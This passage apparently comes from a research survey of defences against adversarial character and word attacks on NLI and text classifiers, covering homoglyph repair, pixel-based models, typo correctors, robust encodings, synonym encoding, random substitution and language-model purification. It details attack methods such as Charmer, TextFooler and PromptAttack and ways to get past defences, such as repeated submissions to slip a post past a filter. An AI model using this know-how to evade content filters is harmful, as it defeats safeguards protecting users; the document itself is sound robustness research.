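Look-alike characters are the hardest to repair because Unicode has so many characters. Boucher's thesis suggests a check that relies less on tables. People often mix languages in a sentence but rarely mix alphabets within a word, so a word with both Latin and Cyrillic letters is suspect. A program can find the word's main alphabet and convert the stray letters to it.

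Discarding a word that mixes alphabets would be a mistake, since an attacker could then remove "not" from a premise by giving it a Cyrillic "о". The check also misses words that can be spelled entirely with Cyrillic lookalikes, such as "peace". A table of lookalike characters would catch these, but neither method can deal with swaps among "l", "I" and "1", which all belong in English text.

Such repairs may fall short when the look-alikes are less exact. In *Text Processing Like Humans Do*, Eger, Şahin and colleagues (2019) replaced letters at random with similar-looking ones, including accented versions, and saw performance drop by up to 82% on tasks such as labelling parts of speech. Rule-based recovery, training on altered text and giving the model information about each letter's shape all helped substantially, but none restored the original performance. Human readers recovered at least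 93% of the characters even when 80% were altered. The study did not test NLI.

Large language models do some of this repair unaided. *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* (2026) reports that popular models recognise many look-alike characters and treat them as the usual ones. To get around this, the attack asked the models about each candidate and kept the ones they failed to recognise.

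For English NLI, string repairs look like the better first choice. They can undo invisible characters, reordering and deletion exactly, with no risk of misreading an ordinary word. OCR adds some protection against look-alikes that are missing from the table, but it was least reliable on those characters.

### Models that read pixels

Another option is to skip OCR and train a model to work directly from the image. This replaces the classifier, so it is not strictly a preprocessing defence, but it relies on the same idea. *Language Modelling with Pixels* (Rust, Lotz and colleagues, 2022) introduced PIXEL, which cuts a strip of drawn text into small squares and learns language by filling in squares hidden during training. Drawing the text takes little time. On a desktop computer, PIXEL's renderer processed 3,944 lines of English a second, compared with 4,783 for a fast BERT tokeniser working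 on one line at a time.

Rust and colleagues compared PIXEL with BERT on SNLI items containing look-alike characters, typos and similar noise. PIXEL's accuracy fell less than BERT's at the higher noise levels, but both models had been fine-tuned on such noise. On unaltered MNLI items, PIXEL scored 78.1% on the matched set and 78.9% on the mismatched set, against 84.0% and 84.2% for BERT. That loss of five to six points is large for a defence, given that the rules in Meta's normaliser lower accuracy by less than one point.

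In *Beyond Clean Accuracy* (October 2026), Tang, Xia and colleagues fine-tuned both models on 24,000 clean MNLI items and then added simulated typing errors. At the highest error rate, 40%, PIXEL lost 7.2% of its clean accuracy and BERT lost 23.7%. But PIXEL started from a lower accuracy. In the paper's other experiments with similar amounts of data, BERT scored about 77% on English NLI and PIXEL between 61% and 66%. Losses of the same proportion would leave both models at roughly 57 to 61%, so PIXEL would match BERT only on text with so many errors that few people would write it.

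PIXEL was also hard to train. At one learning rate (the setting that controls how much each training step changes the model), nine out of ten runs succeeded, but at a slightly higher rate none did. BERT trained successfully every time.

Newer pixel models are also less sensitive to noise than models with tokenisers, though the evidence comes from tasks other than NLI. With about 10% of letters replaced by look-alikes, the models in *MIXAR* (2026) kept 54 to 83% of their clean accuracy on two text-completion and question-answering tests, compared with 26 to 56% for models with tokenisers. *See the Text* (2025) suggests that the loss on clean text is avoidable. After fine-tuning to read its input as an image, Qwen2.5-VL, a 3-billion-parameter model that accepts text and images, averaged 37.77 over five tests, against 37.32 with ordinary text input. Its accuracy on general-knowledge questions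 also fell less under typos and accented letters than with text input.

All of these tests used random noise. *When Vision Fails* instead used a search to choose where to put five accents, and the score of the German–English translation model it tested, which also reads images directly, fell by more than half.

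## Correcting typos or merging words that typos confuse

Correcting a typo such as "outdoosr" takes knowledge of English words, which string rules lack. A defence can use that knowledge to guess the intended word, or it can treat all the words that a typo might confuse as a single word.

### Guessing the intended word

*Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition* (Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton, 2019) puts a small neural network in front of the classifier. The network reads the whole sentence and predicts the correct form of each word, and the classifier reads these predictions instead of the original text.

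The network's input for each word is the first letter, the last letter and a count of each letter in between, regardless of order, so "outdoors" and "outdoros" produce the same input. This design follows psychological studies which found that people can read words with jumbled inner letters as long as the first and last letters stay in place.

The network has a vocabulary of 10,000 words and needs a fallback for the rest. Pruthi and colleagues tried leaving the unknown word as typed, replacing it with "a", and passing it to a second network with a vocabulary of about 78,000 words. The second network gave the most accurate corrections, with 6.9% of words wrong on misspelled film reviews, compared with 10.6% for "a". But using "a" usually protected the classifier better, because it gives an attacker fewer distinct inputs to try. Leaving unknown words as typed lets every new misspelling reach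 the classifier as a new input that might fool it.

Pruthi and colleagues measure this as sensitivity, the number of different outputs an attacker can produce by misspelling one word, divided by the number of misspellings tried. For classifiers such as BERT, sensitivity was 30.3% when the system left unknown words alone, 14.7% when it used the second network for them, and 11.3% when it replaced them with "a".

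On film reviews, one well-chosen typo cut BERT's accuracy from 90.3% to 45.8%, and two cut it to 24.6%. With the corrector and the "a" fallback, accuracy was 88.3% on clean text, 75.0% after one typo and 68.0% after two. Retraining BERT on adversarial typos raised accuracy only slightly after one typo, to 47.0%, and lowered it to 20.2% after two.

They did not test NLI. They chose sentiment and paraphrase detection because changing a character or two doesn't alter the correct label in those tasks, which is less true of NLI. The "a" fallback also looks risky for NLI. On 200 paraphrase items it lowered clean accuracy from 89.0% to 84.0%, because it overwrote correctly spelled names. If "Norway" and "Nigeria" are both outside the network's vocabulary, then "She lives in Norway" and "She lives in Nigeria" both become "She lives in a".

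### A typo in every word

That attack changed at most two words, and it skipped function words and words of fewer than four letters. *Robust Encodings* (Jones, Jia and colleagues, 2020) lets the attacker make one edit in every word. The attacker can insert, delete or replace a letter, or swap two neighbouring letters, as long as the first and last letters stay the same. Under these rules "the" and "was" have 78 possible forms each, counting the correct one, "movie" has 182 and "miserable" has 390. Multiplying these counts gives 431,842,320 versions of "the movie was miserable".

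Longer texts have too many possible combinations of typos for an attack to try them all, so Jones and colleagues used a simple search that changes one word at a time and keeps the five most promising versions. They ran it against BERT with the typo corrector in front, on six tasks from GLUE, a standard collection of language tests. Average accuracy fell from 78.2% to 35.3%, and accuracy on MNLI fell from 75.9% to 23.0%, which is worse than guessing. BERT trained on extra examples with random typos averaged 12.2% under attack.

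The corrector makes some wrong guesses, and an attacker who can alter every word has many chances to find a damaging one. Unfamiliarity with heavily misspelled text is probably not the main problem, because the corrector had seen such text in training.

### Merging words that share a typo

Jones and colleagues proposed robust encodings, or RobEn, which drops the aim of recovering the original word. A fixed function α replaces each word with a code for the cluster it belongs to, and a classifier g, trained on coded text, predicts the label:

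prediction = g(α(x))

If a word and all its typos have the same code, the classifier cannot tell them apart, so no typo in that word can change its answer. Jones and colleagues call this property stability. The codes must also keep different words apart well enough for the classifier to work on ordinary text, which they call fidelity. These goals conflict. Giving every word the same code would be perfectly stable but useless, while giving every word its own code would preserve all the information but not protect against typos that two words share.

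The RobEn example has five words: "at", "aunt", "abet", "about" and "abrupt". Someone who types "aut" may have meant "at" or "aunt". RobEn gives a misspelling the code of the most frequent word it could have come from, here "at". If "aunt" has a different code, an attacker can change the word's code by misspelling it as "aut". Similarly, "aet" could be "at" or "abet", "abot" could be "abet" or "about", and "abrut" could be "about" or "abrupt".

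The simplest method puts words in the same cluster if they share a typo or are linked by a chain of words that do. The words "at", "aunt", "abet", "about" and "abrupt" then all get one code, even though "at" and "about" have no typo in common, because "abet" links them. This maximises stability. A better compromise puts "at" and "aunt" in one cluster, "about" and "abrupt" in another, and "abet" in either. Only "abet", a rare word, then has typos that lead to two different codes.

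To find such compromises automatically, Jones and colleagues score a clustering by

Φ = γ·Fid + (1 − γ)·Stab

Stab = −Σ ρ(w) × (number of codes that w and its typos can reach)

Fid = −Σ ρ(w) × (squared distance between w and the centre of its cluster)

ρ(w) is the frequency of word w. The distance is computed on vectors that have a 1 in the word's own position and 0 everywhere else, and a cluster's centre is the average of its words' vectors, weighted by frequency. The fidelity penalty is therefore small when a common word is merged with rare ones and large when two common words are merged. Both terms are negated penalties, so a higher Φ is better, although the paper sometimes refers to minimising it.

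Suppose that out of 100 occurrences of the five words, 70 are "at", 26 are "about", 2 are "aunt", and "abet" and "abrupt" occur once each. With γ = 0.3, the value used in the experiments, the scores are:

| Clusters | Fid | Stab | Φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each word alone | 0 | −1.06 | −0.742 |
| "at", "aunt", "abet" / "about", "abrupt" | −0.077 | −1.01 | −0.730 |
| All five together | −0.442 | −1.00 | −0.833 |

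The program starts with each word in its own cluster and repeatedly makes the merger that raises Φ most, stopping when no merger raises it. Jones and colleagues built the clusters from 100,000 common English words and used them for all six tasks, though they still had to fine-tune BERT on coded text for each task. The code for a cluster is its most frequent word, so BERT can use what it learned about English in pretraining.

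### Computing the worst case exactly

Accuracy after an ordinary attack is only an upper bound on accuracy against the best possible attacker, because a better attack might succeed where that one failed. With RobEn, the classifier can receive only a few versions of most sentences, however many ways there are to misspell them. A program can therefore list the codes that each word's typos can produce, form every combination and run the classifier on all of them. An item counts as correct only if the classifier gets every version right.

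The result is the exact accuracy against the strongest attacker who obeys the typo rules, including one who has read the table of clusters. Within those rules, the difference between fixed and adaptive attacks disappears. (Certified training also offers a guarantee, but one that may understate the true accuracy.)

About 35% of MNLI items have only one possible coded version. Across the six tasks, 0.009% of items have more than 10,000, and Jones and colleagues counted those as errors.

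The same search attack left RobEn's accuracy on MNLI at 65.3%, but its exact worst-case accuracy is 62.8%, so the search missed some successful attacks. The gap could be much larger for the typo corrector, but nobody can compute its exact worst-case accuracy.

### Results on MNLI and RTE

Two of the six tasks, MNLI and RTE, are NLI. RTE is a small dataset with only two labels, entailment and non-entailment. The table gives percentage accuracy on clean text and then under attack. The accuracies under attack are exact for RobEn and upper bounds for the other systems.

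| System | MNLI | RTE | Average of six tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 84.6 → 0.7 | 71.1 → 1.8 | 86.2 → 6.6 |
| BERT trained on random typos | 83.0 → 15.4 | 63.5 → 1.4 | 83.1 → 12.2 |
| Typo corrector | 75.9 → 23.0 | 54.9 → 21.3 | 78.2 → 35.3 |
| RobEn, all linked words merged | 65.7 → 61.4 | 52.7 → 46.6 | 72.7 → 70.0 |
| RobEn, clusters chosen by Φ | 69.1 → 62.8 | 59.2 → 49.8 | 76.1 → 71.3 |

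RobEn's average of 71.3% is twice the typo corrector's, even though RobEn was tested against a perfect attacker and the corrector against a crude one. The MNLI result is also impressive, since undefended BERT got almost nothing right under attack.

The 49.8% accuracy guaranteed on RTE is no improvement on a program that always answers "entailment". Such a program would get about half the items right, and no typo could change its answer.

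RobEn lowers clean accuracy on MNLI by 15.5 points, the largest loss on any of the six tasks. The loss is 10.7 points on sentiment and only 3.9 on one of the paraphrase tasks. A system that rarely receives adversarial typos would make far more mistakes with RobEn than without it.

### What merging costs NLI

Some mergers replace a word with an unrelated one. Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models*, rebuilt RobEn with clusters chosen by Φ and showed a few film reviews after encoding. Even in words their attack had not touched, "hope" had become "he", "major" "mother", "sound" "said" and "career" "center". A film review contains other clues to its sentiment, but an NLI model could no longer distinguish "She built a career" from "She built a center".

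The scoring formula explains why such common words merge. If two words with frequencies a and b share a typo, and b is the smaller frequency, merging them lowers Fid by 2ab/(a + b), which is always less than 2b, and raises Stab by at least b. With γ = 0.3, the change in Fid lowers the total score by less than 0.6b and the change in Stab raises it by at least 0.7b, so the words merge however common they are. Other words in their clusters can change this result, which is why "at" and "about" stay separate. Jones and colleagues chose γ for the best worst-case accuracy on sentiment, and a value above one third might suit NLI better.

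Negation is especially vulnerable to these merges. "Not" and "next" share the typo "nxt", so the method that follows every link must merge them, and by the calculation above the other method probably does too. The cluster would presumably take the name "not", turning "The clinic opens next Monday" into "The clinic opens not Monday". A classifier trained on such sentences could learn that this code sometimes means "next". But Jones and colleagues point out that a classifier treats a code mostly like its most frequent member, so accuracy would fall most on sentences with "next".

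Better clusters could not remove all of the loss in accuracy. The rules allow a typo that inserts an "o" into "cat" to make "coat". "A cat is on the chair" entails "An animal is on the chair", but "A coat is on the chair" does not. A system that gives the same answer for every permitted typo must therefore get one of these two premises wrong. The errors in the worst-case figures for NLI thus include some reasonable answers, as do those in the figures for word-substitution attacks.

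Guarding against a narrower set of typos loses less accuracy. Jones and colleagues also built clusters against attackers who can only rearrange a word's inner letters. These clusters merge words only if they share the same first letter, last letter and inner letters, in any order. The defended model's accuracy on MNLI was 75.9% both on clean text and in the worst case, while rearranged letters cut undefended BERT's accuracy to 4.9%.

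### Attacks outside the typo rules

The guarantee says nothing about typos that break the rules, and real typos often do. "Outdoosr", for example, changes the last letter of "outdoors".

Abad Rocamora and colleagues tested this with an attack called Charmer. It first puts a space at each position in the text to find the 20 where a change does the most damage. It then tries every available character at those positions and keeps the most harmful edit. It repeats these steps until the label changes or it has made ten edits. Against undefended BERT on MNLI, it overturned every correct answer by changing an average of 1.14 characters in the hypothesis.

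They tested the two defences on film reviews, not on NLI. The table shows Charmer's attack success rate (%) with five rules applied, with one of them removed and with all five removed.

| Rule ignored | Typo corrector | RobEn |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.3 | 1.0 |
| Leave words under four letters alone | 74.6 | 1.0 |
| Edit each word only once | 74.1 | 5.5 |
| Keep the last letter | 93.9 | 71.7 |
| Keep the first letter | 98.6 | 88.9 |
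| Use only lower-case English letters | 99.2 | 98.1 |
| All five | 100 | 100 |

RobEn performed very well when the attacker's edits were restricted, but very poorly when they were not. The corrector did not make the task harder for an unrestricted attacker, who needed 1.28 edits on average, compared with 1.47 against BERT alone.

Typos that split a word with a space were especially harmful, because both defences treat the two halves as separate words. RobEn turned "asto nding" into "also nothing". In another review, replacing one letter of the name "nolan" with a space produced "no an". A stray "no" or "nothing" may not matter much in a long review, but in a short hypothesis it could easily turn entailment into contradiction.

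A defender could widen the rules to cover first and last letters, but then more words would share typos, more clusters would merge and clean accuracy would fall further. Abad Rocamora and colleagues see more promise in retraining. After they trained BERT on Charmer's edits, the success rate of single-character attacks on film reviews fell from 64.0% to 20.3%, and clean accuracy fell from 92.4% to 87.2%. This conflicts with the poor results Pruthi and colleagues got from adversarial training, perhaps because Charmer finds better training examples.

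### Typos and larger models

Larger models cope with random typos much better than BERT copes with deliberately chosen ones. In *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) simulated human typing errors in 12 languages and tested 18 open models with up to 13 billion parameters. NLI suffered less than the other tasks. The Qwen models lost almost nothing at one typo per ten words. Heavier noise did more damage, and the 4-billion-parameter Gemma model's score fell from 55.8% at that rate to 43.2% at seven typos per ten words. The test left numbers and number words unchanged, although these often decide an NLI label.

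Small models remain vulnerable to typos in short inputs. In *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026), severe typos lowered the score of a model with 0.8 billion parameters by 12 points on e-SNLI, a version of SNLI with written explanations, and by 16 points on HANS. The same typos changed at most 3% of its answers on descriptions of medical cases, because these texts repeat their important clues, while a sentence pair in HANS does not. Across the three datasets, the typos changed 16.0% of the small model's answers but only 6.0% of those of a model with 9 billion parameters.

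*Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that typos lowered the accuracy of GPT-5.4, a frontier model, on reasoning tasks, even when the model was allowed to think before answering.

Robustness to random typos is also weak evidence of robustness to an attacker who chooses which letters to change. Abad Rocamora and colleagues ran a faster version of the Charmer attack on Llama 2-Chat, a 7-billion-parameter model from 2023. The attack overturned 97.1% of the model's correct answers on RTE by changing an average of 1.68 characters, all in the hypothesis.

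## Merging synonyms and replacing words at random

Merging words that share a typo does not defend against an attacker who replaces "outdoors" with "outside". *Natural Language Adversarial Defense through Synonym Encoding* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduces the Synonym Encoding Method (SEM), which gives a word and its near-synonyms a single code, so swapping one for another leaves the classifier's input unchanged. Other researchers replace words with randomly chosen synonyms, which makes it harder for an attacker to tell which changes work.

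### One code for each group of synonyms

SEM finds synonyms using word vectors, lists of numbers that place words with similar uses close together. Ordinary vectors often place opposites such as "hot" and "cold" close together too, because they occur in similar sentences. Wang, Jin and colleagues therefore used "counter-fitted" vectors, which are adjusted to bring known synonyms closer together and move known antonyms further apart. SEM treats a word's ten nearest neighbours as its synonyms, excluding any at a distance of 0.5 or more.

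The program goes through the dictionary from the most frequent word to the least. When it reaches a word that has no code, it checks whether any of the word's synonyms has one. If so, the word takes the code of its closest coded synonym. If not, the word becomes its own code. The program then gives the same code to any of the word's synonyms that still lack one. Because it starts with frequent words, the codes tend to be common words. When Wang, Jin and colleagues shuffled the dictionary first, the defence became much weaker.

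The classifier then trains on the encoded text as usual, with no extra data or changes to its architecture. At test time, the same table of codes encodes every input.

The tests used film reviews (IMDB), news stories sorted by topic (AG's News) and questions sorted by topic (Yahoo! Answers). The table gives BERT's percentage accuracy on clean text and under the most damaging of three synonym attacks. Wang, Jin and colleagues ran the attacks on samples of 200 texts.

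| Dataset | Clean, BERT | Clean, with SEM | Attacked, BERT | Attacked, with SEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 92.3 | 89.5 | 24.5 | 89.3 |
| AG's News | 94.6 | 94.1 | 58.5 | 88.5 |
| Yahoo! Answers | 77.7 | 76.2 | 15.7 | 66.4 |

These results may overstate SEM's robustness. On IMDB, all three attacks left accuracy at exactly 89.3%, which suggests that they found very few effective replacements. This is probably because the attacks took their replacements from the same counter-fitted vectors that SEM used to form its groups, so most replacements had the same code as the original word. An attacker with a different thesaurus would find more replacements with different codes.

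Li, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Searching for an Effective Defender*, tested three other defences that rely on synonym lists. On AG's News, the defended models scored 39 to 47% under TextFooler when they shared the attacker's synonyms and 28 to 32% when they used a different set. Undefended BERT scored 19.1%. The benchmark did not include SEM, but SEM depends just as heavily on its synonym table.

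### Why random changes can undo an attack

Wang and Wang (2020), in *Defense of Word-level Adversarial Attacks via Random Substitution Encoding*, considered SEM's fixed codes too restrictive. In both training and testing, they replaced words with synonyms chosen at random each time the model read a text. On IMDB, this lowered the clean accuracy of a bidirectional LSTM, an older type of neural network that reads a text in both directions, from 89.5% to 86.5%. It raised the model's accuracy under PWWS, a synonym attack, from 27.3% to 79.3%.

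Replacing words at random can help because a word-substitution attack usually stops as soon as the predicted label changes. The resulting text is only just across the classifier's decision boundary, and its altered words may cause the error only in combination. Replacing a few more words can break that combination. Ordinary texts tend to be further from the boundary, so the same replacements are less likely to change the prediction.

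In *Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples through Randomized Substitution and Vote*, Wang, Xiong and He (2021) replaced 40% of the words in news stories with a marker for an unknown word. The classifier still got over 90% of the ordinary stories right, and it now got half of the attacked ones right. Random synonyms worked better than the marker because they preserve more of the meaning.

### Finished examples and running attacks

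Wang, Bao and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Textual Adversarial Defense for Pre-trained Language Models*, compared four kinds of change, each following a spelling check:

- **Synonym swaps** replace 25% of the words with random synonyms from WordNet, a hand-built database of word meanings.
- **Inserted adverbs** add a neutral adverb before verbs.
- **Masked-word suggestions** hide part of the sentence and let a language model fill the gap.
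- **Back-translation** translates the sentence into another language and back.

The changes were tested against two kinds of attack. In the fixed attack, adversarial examples were made against undefended BERT, and the change was then applied to them once. In the other, every text the attacker submitted was changed before BERT scored it, so the attacker saw only the scores of changed texts. The table gives BERT's accuracy on SST2, a set of short extracts from film reviews, without retraining on changed text.

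| Change | No attack | TextFooler, finished | TextFooler, running | BERT-Attack, finished | BERT-Attack, running |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.6 | 36.2 | 36.2 | 11.8 | 11.8 |
| Synonym swaps | 90.5 | 59.6 | 74.5 | 35.2 | 68.5 |
| Inserted adverbs | 89.5 | 54.9 | 71.0 | 43.7 | 61.0 |
| Masked-word suggestions | 86.2 | 57.2 | 67.6 | 43.1 | 59.5 |
| Back-translation | 91.5 | 76.6 | 36.0 | 54.1 | 8.5 |

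A defence normally does worse when the attacker can query it, but the first three changes did better. They interfere with the attacker's search. When TextFooler deletes a word to measure its importance, part of the fall in score now comes from random changes elsewhere in the sentence, so the attacker may waste effort on words that hardly matter.

Back-translation was the best defence against finished adversarial examples but did not help against an attack in progress. Wang, Bao and colleagues attribute this to the translator, which is itself a neural network that an attacker can fool. A simpler reason may be that a translation program normally gives the same output for the same input, so it adds no noise to the attacker's scores.

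*Lost In Translation* (Bhandari and Chen, 2023) found a similar weakness on film reviews. Examples from six attacks were passed through Spanish, German and French, and on average over 66% of them were undone by at least one of the languages. This figure overstates the protection, since a defender wouldn't know which language to trust. About half of TextFooler's examples survived translation through any one language.

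Bhandari and Chen then added translation to the attack. The modified attack translates each candidate text into chosen languages and back, and keeps only versions that still fool the classifier. Every successful example is therefore certain to survive translation into those languages and back, but TextFooler succeeded 70.7% as often as before on one set of reviews and 60.0% as often on another. When the attack used French and German, 72.9% of the examples also survived translation into Spanish and back, which the attack had not used, compared with 50.6% for plain TextFooler.

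### Averaging out the noise

An attacker can remove much of the randomness by submitting the same text several times and averaging the scores. Averaging *n* scores reduces the noise by a factor of √*n*. Wang, Bao and colleagues tried this with five random copies of each text against a system that combined synonym swaps with a detector for suspicious inputs. On MNLI, the system's accuracy fell from 68.1% to 63.4% under TextFooler and from 66.5% to 60.2% under BERT-Attack.

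They conclude that averaging helps attackers little, because a sentence has a limited number of synonym combinations and few of them still work after random swaps. But averaging five copies cuts the noise by only a little more than half, whereas averaging a hundred would cut it to a tenth. TextFooler needs about 60 queries for an SNLI item, so averaging a hundred copies of each query would take about 6,000. That many queries would be easy for an attacker with a copy of the model but conspicuous on a public service.

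An attacker who needs to get only one post past a filter doesn't have to average over the random swaps. If the swaps make the classifier mislabel a text one time in ten, submitting it ten times gives a 65% chance of at least one error.

Voting makes such lucky errors rarer. Wang, Xiong and He make 25 randomly altered copies of each text and add up the classifier's scores. They tested this on AG's News with a small convolutional network, an older design than BERT. Accuracy was 86.0% against TextFooler examples generated beforehand and 85.0% when the attacker could query the whole system. The accuracy of a rival method that always replaces rare words with their most frequent synonym fell from 77.5% to 50.7%, probably because an attacker can learn to use only common words.

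The way a defence counts votes can make it look safer than it is. SAFER, a defence from 2020, also classifies copies of the input with words swapped at random. When Li, Xu and colleagues tested it against TextFooler on AG's News, its accuracy was 31.8% if it averaged the copies' scores and 78.6% if it reported each label's share of the votes. Most copies vote the same way, so the shares barely move until the label is about to change, and the attacker cannot tell whether a replacement has helped. An attack that needs only the final label would not have this problem. Li, Xu and colleagues therefore recommend averaging scores when testing a defence. Wang, Xiong and He add up scores, so this objection does not apply to their 85.0%.

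### "Man", "person" and "woman"

For NLI, a list of synonyms must preserve the general sense of a sentence and keep general words apart from specific ones. Word vectors are poor at making this distinction. For example, TextFooler replaced "kid" with "girl" using counter-fitted vectors like those in SEM. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks? (2022)* found that similarity between word vectors cannot easily identify some kinds of invalid replacement.

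Suppose that "person" lies within 0.5 of both "man" and "woman", but counter-fitting has pushed "man" and "woman" further apart than that. If SEM reaches "man" first, it encodes both "man" and "person" as "man". When it reaches "woman", it finds that its neighbour "person" already has the code "man", so it encodes "woman" as "man" too. Starting with either of the other words would change the code but still merge all three.

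The premise "A man is repairing a bicycle" entails "A person is repairing a bicycle" and, if both sentences describe the same scene, contradicts "A woman is repairing a bicycle". If the premise has "person" and the hypothesis has "man", the label is neutral. SEM turns both sentences in all three pairs into "A man is repairing a bicycle". The classifier must then give all three pairs the same label, so it gets at least two wrong, and training on encoded text cannot help.

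Random swaps keep some of this information, and how much they keep depends on how many words they change. Suppose each of the two nouns has a fixed chance of being swapped for one of the other two words, and the classifier labels every edited pair correctly. The table shows how often the edited pair keeps the original label.

| Premise | Hypothesis | Correct label | 25% chance of a swap | 60% chance of a swap |
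|---|---|---|---|---|
| man | person | Entailment | 86% | 61% |
| man | woman | Contradiction | 58% | 25% |
| person | man | Neutral | 66% | 28% |

At a replacement rate of 25%, a majority vote over many copies would get all three pairs right. At 60%, the rate that Wang, Xiong and He used for news stories and questions, entailment is the most common label for every pair. The vote would then label the contradiction as entailment, and using more copies would only make that error more consistent.

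WordNet would be safer here than word vectors, because it doesn't list "woman" as a synonym of "man". Some of the other random changes are riskier. Inserting an adverb into a hypothesis adds a claim that the premise may not support. Masked-word suggestions only have to fit the sentence, so they can change its meaning. *TextFlint (2021)*, the toolkit behind the four changes, gives the example of "history lesson" becoming "story", and in the examples from Wang, Bao and colleagues a musical from India becomes one from China. The defence in *Using Random Perturbations to Mitigate Adversarial Attacks on Sentiment Analysis Models (2022)* sometimes drops a word, which would reverse the meaning if the word were "not".

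### Results on MNLI

The best NLI evidence for random swaps without a detector comes from *Defending Pre-trained Language Models from Adversarial Word Substitution Without Performance Sacrifice* (Bao, Wang and Zhao, 2021), which tested SAFER on MNLI with BERT. SAFER lowered clean accuracy from 84.0% to 82.1% and raised accuracy under TextFooler from 11.3% to 54.7%. Training on adversarial examples instead gave 82.3% clean accuracy and 33.4% under TextFooler. Random swaps therefore reduce accuracy on ordinary MNLI items much less than the bicycle example might suggest, probably because most swaps don't replace the word that decides the label.

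Bao and colleagues' own system did better, with 82.6% on clean items and 67.8% under attack. The 2022 version by Wang, Bao and colleagues scored 82.7% and 68.1%. Both systems swap words only in inputs a detector has flagged and retrain the classifier on randomly altered text, so these gains do not come from random swaps alone. The attack in the 2022 tests changed only the hypothesis.

In tests on film reviews, most of the gain in robustness seemed to come from the swaps. Adding them to a model already trained on adversarial examples raised its accuracy under the TextFooler attack from 34.6% to 72.8%. Adding the detector lowered this to 66.0% but raised clean accuracy from 85.0% to 86.6%.

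SEM has no NLI results, and its small accuracy losses on other tasks are a poor guide to how it would do on NLI. To check that merging words would not lose too much meaning, Wang, Jin and colleagues replaced 10% of the words in news stories with arbitrary dictionary words, and accuracy fell by only 2.4%. But a news story contains plenty of other clues to its topic, whereas MNLI texts average 11 words. Merging words that share typos lowered MNLI accuracy by 15.5 points. Merging synonyms does less damage than merging unrelated words, but SEM would probably still lose more accuracy on NLI than the half a point it lost on news.

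## Having a language model rewrite the input

A language model can try to undo an attack by rewriting the text the way an ordinary writer might have put it, which researchers call purification. Random word swaps, by contrast, disrupt an attack by adding more changes. A single rewriting model can deal with typos, strange synonyms and stray symbols together, without a separate table for each. But it can also change the meaning, and the fluency of the output doesn't show whether it has.

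### Masking words and refilling them

*Text Adversarial Purification as Defense against Adversarial Attacks* (Li, Song and Qiu, 2022) adapts a defence from image recognition, where a program adds noise to an attacked image and a generative model then removes the noise, ideally along with the attack. For text, the noise consists of masks. The program makes ten copies of the input, masks random words in each and inserts extra masks between words. BERT replaces every mask with a likely word, the classifier scores all ten copies, and the average score determines the label.

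BERT was originally trained to fill gaps in text, so the simplest version needs no special training. In the full version, a single BERT model both refills the gaps and classifies the text. Li and colleagues trained it on both tasks at once, adding small harmful changes to its word vectors, so this version also changes the classifier.

They tested the defence on film reviews and AG's News, not on NLI. TextFooler could query the whole system and choose from 50 synonyms per word. It cut undefended BERT's accuracy to 2.8% on the reviews and 19.4% on the news stories, while the defended model was 51.0% and 34.9% accurate. The defence lowered clean accuracy by little more than a percentage point on each dataset. Using ten copies instead of one raised accuracy from 63% to 86% on a sample of 100 reviews, with TextFooler limited to 12 synonyms per word.

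The refilled texts often contain wrong details. In one review, "powerboards" became "skateboards", but the review was still classified as positive. The defence also helped less on news stories, which average 40 words, than on reviews, which average 220. An NLI hypothesis is shorter than either, and if the mask falls on the word that decides the label, BERT cannot reliably recover it.

### Training a model to reverse the attack

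In *Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite*, Gupta, Blum and colleagues (2023) trained a model, ATINTER, to undo attacks by rewriting the input. ATINTER is built on the 220-million-parameter version of T5, a Google model that turns one text into another. They ran the TextFooler attack on a task's training items, saved the text after each word replacement, and trained T5 to turn each saved version back into the original. They also trained it to copy unaltered text, so that it would leave ordinary inputs unchanged.

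Gupta and colleagues trained a separate rewriter for each of four tasks, including MNLI. For MNLI, they tested on 1,000 matched items, with BERT as the classifier and no limit on the number of queries. TextFooler needed 158 queries per item with the rewriter and 81 without it, which indicates that the attack was querying the whole system. The after-attack accuracies below are derived from the attack success rates they report.

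| Attack on MNLI | What it changes | BERT (%) | With ATINTER (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 83.5 | 83.0 |
| TextFooler | Words | 0.9 | 13.4 |
| PWWS | Words | 2.0 | 9.0 |
| BAE | Words, with replacements from BERT | 16.1 | 16.9 |
| TextBugger | Words and characters | 3.5 | 8.1 |
| DeepWordBug | Characters | 3.5 | 7.9 |

The loss of half a point on clean items is very small, but the method also gives very little protection. On AG's News, the same method raised accuracy under TextFooler from about 17% to 69%. A partial repair is often enough for a news story, whereas an NLI item may depend on restoring one particular word. A rewriter trained on film reviews barely helped on MNLI, lowering TextFooler's success rate from 98.9% to 97.2%. Larger rewriters did better on film reviews, where the share of correct answers that survived, averaged over the five attacks, rose from 22% with the smallest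 T5 to 46% with a 3-billion-parameter version.

These figures are much lower than the 67.8% that Bao and colleagues reported for their own system on MNLI, but the tests were not equally hard. When Gupta and colleagues ran TextFooler against that same system, its accuracy on MNLI was about 8%. The accuracy of SAFER, the random-swap defence, was about 1% in their test, compared with 54.7% in Bao and colleagues' test. Attack settings can evidently matter more than the choice of defence, so only results from the same test are comparable.

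### Prompting a large model to clean the text

In *Large Language Model Sentinel*, Lin and Zhao (2024) present LLAMOS, which requires no training. They prompt a large language model to clean the text before another call to a large model classifies it. In the prompt, they describe the task and warn that an attacker may have altered some of the sentences. They tell the model to keep the meaning, leave ordinary sentences unchanged and modify attacked ones so that they receive the correct label. Their practical advice includes changing as few characters as possible, correcting clear spelling errors and removing redundant symbols.

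The tests covered six GLUE tasks, including RTE and both versions of MNLI, with GPT-3.5 and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. The attack was PromptAttack, from *An LLM can Fool Itself* (Xu, Kong and colleagues, 2023). It gives GPT-3.5 an item with its correct label and asks for a new version that means the same but that GPT-3.5 will misclassify. The prompt specifies one of nine kinds of edit. A filter rejects versions that differ too much from the original, and the attack then picks the most similar of the remaining versions that the model misclassifies. On MNLI it alters only the premise.

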